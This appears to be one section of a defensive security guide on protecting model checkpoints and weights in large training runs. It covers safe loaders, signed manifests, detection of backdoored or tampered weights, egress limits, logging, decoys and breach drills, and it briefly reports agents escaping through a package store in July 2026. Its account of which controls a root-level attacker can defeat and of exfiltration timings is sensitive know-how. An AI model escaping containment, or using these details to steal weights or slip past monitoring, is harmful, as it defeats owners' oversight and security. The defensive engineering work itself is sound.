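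Distributed Checkpoint can write safetensors files, but it still defaults to PyTorch's own pickle-based format. In 2025, PyTorch said that its safetensors reader and writer did not yet support sharded checkpoints well, because the format records less about each piece than Distributed Checkpoint's index does. A team that switches to safetensors should test resharding first. The safetensors option also bypasses the encryption program described earlier.

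Changing the format of the shards does not change the index. According to PyTorch's documentation, the index can use any format from which the reader can rebuild the same objects. A team could store it as JSON and write a short loader that accepts only the expected fields. Teams that make saves write-only already have to replace the function that writes the index, so they can make both changes together.

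A model file that uses JSON can still run malicious code when someone loads it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) describes six previously unknown flaws that allowed this in the "safe mode" of Keras, a deep-learning library, and in Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models. Both tools advertise security and store a model's description as JSON. In one case, Keras silently ignored safe mode for files in an older format. The researchers also showed that attackers could distribute malicious files through Hugging Face without its scanners detecting them.

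Both tools rebuild a complete model from the file, so the file determines which functions the loader calls. A training job already has the model's code and needs only the numbers, so it can use a much stricter loader. The study is therefore stronger evidence against formats advertised as restoring whole models safely than against safetensors. The researchers classified PyTorch's restricted mode but did not attack it, so the study doesn't show how strong that mode is.

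### Loading in a process without credentials

Loaders can have flaws whatever the format, so the program that parses a checkpoint should hold no credentials or other secrets. One process can use the reader credential to download the files without interpreting them. A second process, with no credentials or network access, parses the files and puts the numbers in memory it shares with the training program. A dedicated reader machine can be even simpler, because it can forward the shards' bytes without parsing them.

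The operating system can also limit what the parsing process may do. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* that loading a model normally involves a narrow and predictable set of actions. Their tool, RE-MOAT, watches the requests a program makes to the operating system and flags anything unexpected. In their tests on 77,974 models from Hugging Face and 31 working attacks, it missed no attacks and raised no false alarms.

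These tests covered models that a user downloads and runs on one machine. Ranks in a training job constantly connect to each other and to storage, so a list of normal actions for the whole training program would be long and would let an attacker do more. A parsing process that only reads local files and writes to shared memory needs a very short list.

Isolating the process that parses a checkpoint protects the machine and its credentials, but code that runs inside that process can still change the model's weights as they pass through it.

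### Names, shapes and sizes

A loader should check that each checkpoint matches the run's configuration. PyTorch already does some of this. It raises an error if the checkpoint is missing one of the model's tensors, and it checks that each loaded tensor has the right size. But the size check is a Python "assert" statement, which Python skips when run with optimization turned on.

These checks happen after PyTorch has unpickled the index, too late to stop code hidden there. A team with its own index format can check more, and earlier:

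- The index lists exactly the expected tensors, with the expected shapes and number types.
- The pieces of each tensor cover it completely and do not overlap.
- Every file path stays inside the checkpoint's own folder.
- Each file has the size that the index implies, about 0.73 GB per rank in the hypothetical run.

Path checks prevent an altered index from directing ranks to files elsewhere, such as shards from another run. But they do not detect a swap between two tensors of the same shape, and large models have many such tensors because their layers are nearly identical in structure.

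### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 32-byte value, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same value. A manifest lists the files in a checkpoint with the hash of each one. If a file no longer matches its hash, it has been changed or damaged.

To build a signed manifest, each rank computes the hash of its shard from memory while uploading, then sends the hash to a service outside the training cluster. If hashing is as fast as the encryption described earlier, it adds about 0.4 seconds per shard. The service checks the pod's identity token, accepts only one hash per shard, and signs the finished manifest with a private key that the nodes never hold. The nodes need only the public key to verify the signature when they restart.

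Workers must not be able to write to the manifest, or an attacker could replace a shard and its hash together. If the manifest is protected and a compromised node overwrites another node's shard, the shard's hash will not match the one in the manifest, and the ranks will not load the file.

If each file has a single hash, a rank that needs only a quarter of a file after a layout change must download all of it to check the hash. Hashing each 64 MB part separately lets the rank download and check only the parts it needs. One checkpoint of the hypothetical run then has 196,608 hashes, which take up about 6.3 MB.

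A signed manifest shows that nobody changed the files after the ranks reported their hashes. But if an attacker on node 700 alters the weights before a rank hashes them, the hash matches the altered weights and every later check succeeds. Giving each node its own signing key would help investigators identify the node that wrote a bad shard, but an attacker with root on the node can sign with that key too.

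### Finding silently altered weights

An attacker might alter weights to damage the model or to add a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular input. The altered file would load normally, and its numbers would look ordinary.

If the run trains several identical copies of the model, comparing their weights can reveal tampering. After every training step, the copies combine their gradients, the adjustments that each copy computes from its own data, and apply the same update, so their weights should stay identical to the last bit if the software is deterministic. With 16 copies, if an attacker changes the weights on one node, that piece of the model will differ from the other 15 copies of it. Each node holds 94 GB in that arrangement, which eight cores could hash in about six seconds.

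The checking service should hash the stored shard itself and compare the result with hashes from the other copies, because a compromised node could report the correct hash and upload something else. This comparison doesn't detect an attacker who tampers with gradients instead of weights, because the training software adds the false gradients to those from the other nodes, and all 16 copies end up with the same wrong weights.

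Recomputing some of the training can catch false gradients. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system that lets outsiders verify how a developer trained a model. It works like this:

1. At each step, the system records fingerprints of the weights, optimizer state and training data, and a fingerprint of the result.
2. It signs each record and links it to the previous one, so that nobody can later remove or alter a step unnoticed.
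3. It replays a random sample of about 1% of the steps and compares the results with the records.

If someone swaps the weights between two steps, the fingerprints no longer connect. In tests on a model with 100 million parameters, the system detected random changes to the weights almost every time. It also caught changes optimized to evade the fingerprint whenever they meaningfully affected the model's output.

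A false step is harder to catch because only a replay reveals it. If the system replays each step with 1% probability, it has a 1% chance of catching a single false step, a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100, and a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300. Replay therefore works better against attacks that need many false steps than against a single large change.

The system added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use for a model with two billion parameters on two GPUs. If the time overhead were the same for the hypothetical run, whose model is about 500 times as large, it would cost about $4.5 million a month at the assumed $2 per GPU-hour. That is a guess, because Liu and Sharma did not test anything near that size. They also assume that the attacker has only user-level control of the training program and cannot forge the component that signs the records. That component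 runs on the trainer's own machine and relies on disguised code for protection. An attacker with root has more control than they assume. The signing and replays would be more trustworthy on separate machines, but moving the data there would add to the cost.

### Promoting checkpoints to an archive

The checks above are most useful if no worker can alter a checkpoint after it passes them. A promotion step prevents such changes by using a second bucket, the archive, to which workers have no write access. A separate promoter identity can read the workers' bucket and create new objects in the archive. The promoter runs outside the training cluster, as the token broker does.

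When a commit marker appears, the promoter works through these steps:

1. It downloads each shard and compares its hash with the one the rank reported.
2. It passes the index to a process without credentials, which checks the names, shapes, sizes and paths.
3. It uploads the bytes it has just checked to the archive.
4. It writes the signed manifest last, which makes the checkpoint available for restores.

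Uploading the checked bytes is safer than having the store copy the original by name, because a compromised worker could replace the object between the check and the copy. If the bucket keeps old versions, the promoter can instead request a copy of the exact version it checked.

The delay depends on how many machines do the work. A 100 Gbit/s link can receive and send at full speed at the same time, so a machine can upload one part while it downloads the next. If a failure happens before promotion finishes, the run has to restart from the previous checkpoint, which is 30 minutes older:

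| Promoter machines | Time to check and copy 12 TB | Failures that fall in this window | Average extra loss per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 minutes | 53% | 4,369 GPU-hours |
| 4 | 4 minutes | 13% | 1,092 GPU-hours |
| 16 | 1 minute | 3% | 273 GPU-hours |

The last column assumes that every restart uses the archive. Restarting from copies in other nodes' memory would avoid most of this loss, but those copies haven't passed through the promoter, so the nodes must load them with the same strict loader.

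A team with a strict loader can reasonably let the training run resume from the newest unpromoted checkpoint, because the loader makes it hard for the files to run code. The promoter's basic checks would probably miss a subtle change to the weights anyway. Evaluation jobs, other teams and anyone releasing the model should load checkpoints only from the archive.

The promoter can also run the model on text it did not see in training and compare its error with the training log. This check can run after the copy, so it need not delay a restart. It would catch badly damaged weights, but probably not a backdoor.

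If operators learn that an attacker took over a node on Tuesday, they can return to Monday's checkpoint in the archive, which no worker has been able to change since. Going back three days would discard about 1.2 million GPU-hours of the hypothetical run's work, or $2.4 million. For a clean checkpoint to be available, the archive has to keep checkpoints for longer than a break-in is likely to go unnoticed.

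## How to stop credentials working outside the cluster, detect misuse and test the limits

A checkpoint credential normally works from any computer that can reach the storage service. If network rules make the store accept requests only from the cluster's own network, a thief has to use the credential from inside the cluster and send the data out through the cluster's external connection, where the owner can monitor and slow the traffic.

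### Rules at each end of the connection

Cloud providers offer private endpoints, which connect a customer's network to a storage service without using the public internet. An administrator can set rules at both ends.

An AWS bucket policy can refuse every request that doesn't arrive through a named endpoint. If an attacker copies node 700's credential to a laptop, requests from the laptop fail even though the credential is valid. A leaked presigned link fails there too, because S3 checks the rule when someone uses the link. The rule doesn't stop an attacker who sends requests from node 700 itself.

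On the cluster side, a rule on the endpoint can allow access only to buckets in the owner's account. This stops an attacker on a node from copying checkpoints to an outside bucket, even with credentials for that bucket. Limits on the node's role can't prevent this, because they don't apply to uploads made under the attacker's identity.

The endpoint rule helps only if the nodes have no other way out, so the administrator must also remove their route to the internet. Data can leave through other cloud services too, such as message queues, and each needs its own rule.

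Google's VPC Service Controls draws a perimeter around a company's projects and blocks both outside requests to their buckets and copies from their buckets to outside ones. This stops a thief from copying data directly to their own bucket, which Google's ordinary permissions allow. On Azure, a storage account can refuse all public traffic and accept connections only through private endpoints.

Mistakes in these rules can stop a run. Amazon's container registry keeps image data in a bucket that AWS owns, so nodes can't download their training image unless the endpoint rule allows reads from that bucket. The bucket rule must also allow the networks of the broker, the cleaner and the promoter, which run outside the cluster. Administrators should try the bucket rule on an empty bucket first, because a mistake can lock them out too.

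### Tokens tied to one machine or key

Network rules treat all machines in the cluster alike, so a credential stolen from node 700 would still work on node 701.

AWS labels a machine role's temporary credentials with the private network and address of the machine that received them. A policy can then refuse requests from any other address. Teams that use Pod Identity should first check that their pods' credentials carry the same labels.

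Some systems tie a token to a cryptographic key instead. The program must prove with each request that it holds the key, so the token alone is useless. If the key sits in a security chip that never releases it, an attacker with root can use the token on the node but not elsewhere. Both the storage service and the checkpoint library have to support this.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes a design that does not trust the node's operating system. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to withstand the most capable state attackers. Each AI chip would prove its identity and firmware with keys built into the hardware, and only the chip could decrypt the data it receives. Root access would then no longer be enough to read the model in GPU memory. Current chips fall short of this. The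 protections in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depend partly on the machine's main processor.

| Control | Theft it stops | Theft it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket accepts only the cluster's endpoint | Using a stolen token or link from outside | Reading from a compromised node |
| Endpoint allows only the owner's buckets | Copying to an outside bucket through the endpoint | Sending data out by another route |
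| Token tied to a machine's address | Using the token on another machine | Using it on the same machine |
| Token tied to a key in a security chip | Using a copied token anywhere else | Using it on the same machine |

### Limits on outgoing data

Once both network rules are in place, an attacker has to copy the weights out through the cluster's outside connection. If the owner limits the cluster's total outgoing traffic to 1 Gbit/s, copying 2 TB takes about 4.4 hours instead of 160 seconds, which gives staff time to react.

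The outbound bandwidth limit has to apply to the whole cluster. With a separate limit of 1 Gbit/s on each node, an attacker who controlled all 2,048 nodes through a poisoned image could send 2 TB in about eight seconds. The limit also has to exclude traffic to the object store, because the hypothetical run saves 576 TB a day.

A thief may need less than 4.4 hours. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, advises owners to assume that a thief will keep only 4 bits of each weight, because models still work fairly well that way. The hypothetical model would then take up 0.5 TB, which a thief could copy out in 67 minutes. The report also warns that stealing as little as a quarter of the weights might be useful for some models, which would cut the time to 17 minutes.

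| Limit on the cluster's outgoing traffic | Time to send 2 TB | Time to send 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 160 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 67 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 19 days | 4.6 days |

The limit has to leave room for normal traffic. If each node sent 10 KB of logs and measurements a second to an outside service, the cluster would send 164 Mbit/s. A tighter limit would require keeping the logging system inside the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results inside the boundary too, and sending out only summaries.

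A thief could stay under a 1 Gbit/s limit by copying data out at 100 Mbit/s. At that speed, 0.5 TB would take 11 hours and might not set off an alarm based only on speed. An alarm on the daily total would be more likely to detect the theft, because it would add more than a quarter to the 1.8 TB of logs.

These limits work because weights are large, so they don't protect small secrets such as training code. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some research methods.

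### What AI companies say they do

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes how the company protected its research clusters. OpenAI blocked outgoing traffic except to approved destinations and used private connections to reach the storage that held model weights. Access to that storage needed approval from several people and expired after a set period.

In July 2026, agents escaped through OpenAI's package store even though outgoing traffic was blocked by default. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI plans for an attacker who controls a node or even an entire cluster. The company is closing indirect routes through shared services and private links, and preventing workloads from changing their own network boundaries. It is also adding alarms for unusual volumes of data, tripwires, and automated programs that regularly test the controls.

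OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", with many workloads on hold until they met the new requirements.

Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing bandwidth in 2025. In its report on the security measures for Claude Opus 4, it calls the limits preliminary and doesn't give the rate. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to be low enough to make stealing weights undetected very difficult. To set them, it had to work out where its data was going, which also improved its detection. The security measures were not designed to stop states that target the company specifically.

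Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, that fewer people and automated accounts have permanent access to systems that hold weights, and that internal services must verify each other's identity. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that fully isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation slows down work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

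*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes limiting how many people can access weights on their own and having researchers work through controlled interfaces instead.

These are the companies' own descriptions, and none of them specifies what a training node's storage credential is allowed to do. The closest is Anthropic's statement that it reduced the number of automated accounts with permanent access.

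### What RAND's security levels ask for

RAND's report defines five security levels for model weights. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, and SL5 is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Each level includes the measures of the lower levels. The last row of the table below comes from the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which builds on RAND's levels.

| Level | Credentials and access | Copies and outgoing data |
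|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Log which account accessed the weights, and when | Encrypt the weights in storage |
| SL2 | Remove unnecessary permissions often, and keep logs that nobody can edit | Store weights only on servers, and prevent or search for unauthorized copies |
| SL3 | Give nobody permanent access, and allow access only through restricted interfaces | Keep few central copies, with several people approving each new one |
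| SL4 | Protect the logs in hardware, and investigate any unfamiliar activity | Limit all outgoing data in hardware, for example to 5% of the weights' size a year |
| SL5 draft | Require two people for sensitive operations on weights or their keys | Connect to no outside network, and move large amounts only on encrypted physical media |

A training node that can read a whole checkpoint bucket would not meet RAND's SL3, which rules out direct read access to any copy of the weights, even for authorized users. RAND notes that many common research tools don't meet it either.

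Old checkpoints are a problem from SL2 upward. RAND lists leftover training checkpoints among the copies that companies forget to secure, and the hypothetical run creates 48 checkpoints a day.

Most runs in a public cloud can't meet SL4, and RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't either. The checkpoint store would have to be inside the protected area, because a limit of 5% of 0.5 TB lets only 25 GB out a year and the run saves 12 TB every half hour.

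RAND presents its levels as benchmarks for judging security measures, not as a formal standard. The SL5 draft is version 0.1 and mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. Neither document replaces checking what each credential allows.

### Logs that identify the node

If 2,048 nodes share one identity, the storage logs show that a checkpoint was read but not which machine read it. On AWS, every temporary session has a name that appears in the logs. A machine role's sessions are named after the machine's ID, and a broker can choose a name such as "run-7-node-700". Nodes shouldn't choose their own session names, because an attacker on one node could use another's.

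Per-node names make theft much easier to see. Suppose an attacker uses a restart to read the 4 TB of stored weights. If the run trains 16 copies of the model, the store already sends 192 TB during the restart, so the theft adds only 2% to the total. Per-node names make it possible to check each node's reads separately. Each node should read about 94 GB, and the attacker's node would read more than 40 times that.

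AWS and Google Cloud don't log reads of individual objects unless the customer turns this on. AWS's list price for this logging has long been $0.10 per 100,000 requests. The hypothetical run would make about 11 million upload requests a day with 64 MB parts, plus nearly 3 million reads if it restarted 13 times. Logging them all would cost about $400 a month, not counting the cost of storing and searching the logs.

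Requests for training data cost far more to log. If every rank read one file a second, the cluster would make 1.4 billion requests a day, which would cost about $42,000 a month to log. AWS lets customers choose which buckets to log, so a team can log every request to the checkpoint bucket and monitor only total volumes for the training data.

The logs belong in a separate cloud account that the nodes can't change. At SL4, RAND recommends hardware that lets data flow only one way, into the log system.

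### Alerts and decoys

Under the write-only design, a training node never reads from the checkpoint bucket, so a single refused read justifies an alert. This works only if the team has removed the checks that PyTorch and Orbax make while saving, because otherwise every save sets off false alarms.

The reader identity should be active only during restarts. With 13 ten-minute restarts a day, it is idle for 91% of the day. An alert should fire if it reads anything while the scheduler shows the run as training, or if the broker issues more grants than there were restarts.

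Cloud providers also watch for stolen credentials. Amazon GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, raises an alert when a machine role's credentials are used outside AWS or from another AWS account. It can't catch an attacker who uses the credentials on the machine they came from.

Decoys can catch an intruder who steals credentials. A team can put a fake checkpoint in the bucket, without a commit marker so that restarting jobs don't try to load it, and raise an alert whenever anyone accesses it. It can also leave a fake access key with no permissions on each node and raise an alert on any attempt to use it. RAND recommends decoys at SL3, including fake weights, but warns that many experts consider them ineffective. A careful attacker may recognise them, so they should only supplement the other alerts.

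Without a limit on outgoing traffic, the first alert may arrive only as the theft ends. AWS typically delivers its logs about five minutes after a request, and a thief with a 100 Gbit/s link can read the weights in 320 seconds.

### Attempts that should fail

Policies can look correct and still allow something the administrator missed, so the team should try the attacks from a live training node. Testers should use dummy files of random data, stored under the real paths, and run each attack both from the training pod and as root.

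| Attempt from a training node | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Read a file in an old checkpoint's folder | Access denied, and an alert names the node |
| List and read another run's folder | Both denied |
| Overwrite an existing file | The store rejects the write, or the team can restore the old version |
| Delete a file, then its older versions | Both denied |
| Copy a file to a bucket in an outside account | Denied with the node's credential and with the outside account's own |
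| Use the node's token from a machine outside the cluster | Denied, and an alert arrives |
| Use the node's token on another node | Denied, if the team relies on machine-bound tokens |
| Send a large file to an outside server from 16 nodes at once | Blocked, or the total stays under the cluster's limit |

Before each attempt to read a forbidden file from the node, testers should read the same file with an identity that has permission. S3 also refuses the node's request for a file that doesn't exist, so a mistyped name looks the same as a successful defence.

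If any forbidden attempt succeeds, the run should not start until the team has fixed the cause. If the store blocks the attempt but no alert arrives, the team should fix the alert and repeat the test.

One test before the run is not enough, because agents, images and policies change. RAND's SL4 calls for software inside the protected area that keeps trying to send data out. An expert told RAND that classified networks cut off from the internet still have about 300 unintended communications a year. In the hypothetical run, a small program on every node could make the storage attempts when the node starts. Ten attempts per node come to 20,480 requests, fewer than one save makes. An attacker could hide among the alerts that staff expect from tests, so staff should also run some tests at times few people know in advance.

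### A timed restore

A restore test shows whether the run can work within the limits. The team restarts the whole job using the reader identity and records the time from the stop to the first new training step. The test should use all 2,048 nodes, because storage bottlenecks may not appear in small trials. A second test should use fewer nodes, such as 1,792, to check that permissions still work when the layout changes.

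The restore passes if every rank loads the right checkpoint, the model's error continues from its earlier value, and the restart takes no more than an agreed amount of extra time. Two minutes is a reasonable allowance with 16 reader machines, which should need about one minute to read and pass on the data. Afterwards, a tester tries the expired read credential from a training node, and the store must refuse it. The test fails if engineers have to give the nodes broader access to finish the restore, even if the restart is within the time limit.

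### A drill for one compromised node

The last test measures how quickly people respond. A tester takes a credential from node 700, keeps a copy, and touches a decoy. The staff on duty, who don't know the time in advance, must then:

1. identify node 700 from the alert
2. cut it off from the network and block its credentials
3. keep the scheduler from using the node again
4. restart the run with a spare

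The time allowed depends on the outgoing limit:

time to detect + time to block < smallest useful theft ÷ outgoing limit

Sending 0.5 TB at 1 Gbit/s takes 67 minutes, so that is the limit for responding, and half an hour is a safer target. A team that took more than five and a half hours, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, would need to keep outgoing traffic below 200 Mbit/s.

The drill passes if the team meets the target, the tester's copy of the credential no longer works anywhere, other jobs keep running and the run resumes on a spare node. Under a shared role, blocking one node usually blocks them all, so the drill also shows whether per-node access works. The staff should leave node 700 switched on until investigators have copied its memory, because a reboot would erase much of the evidence.
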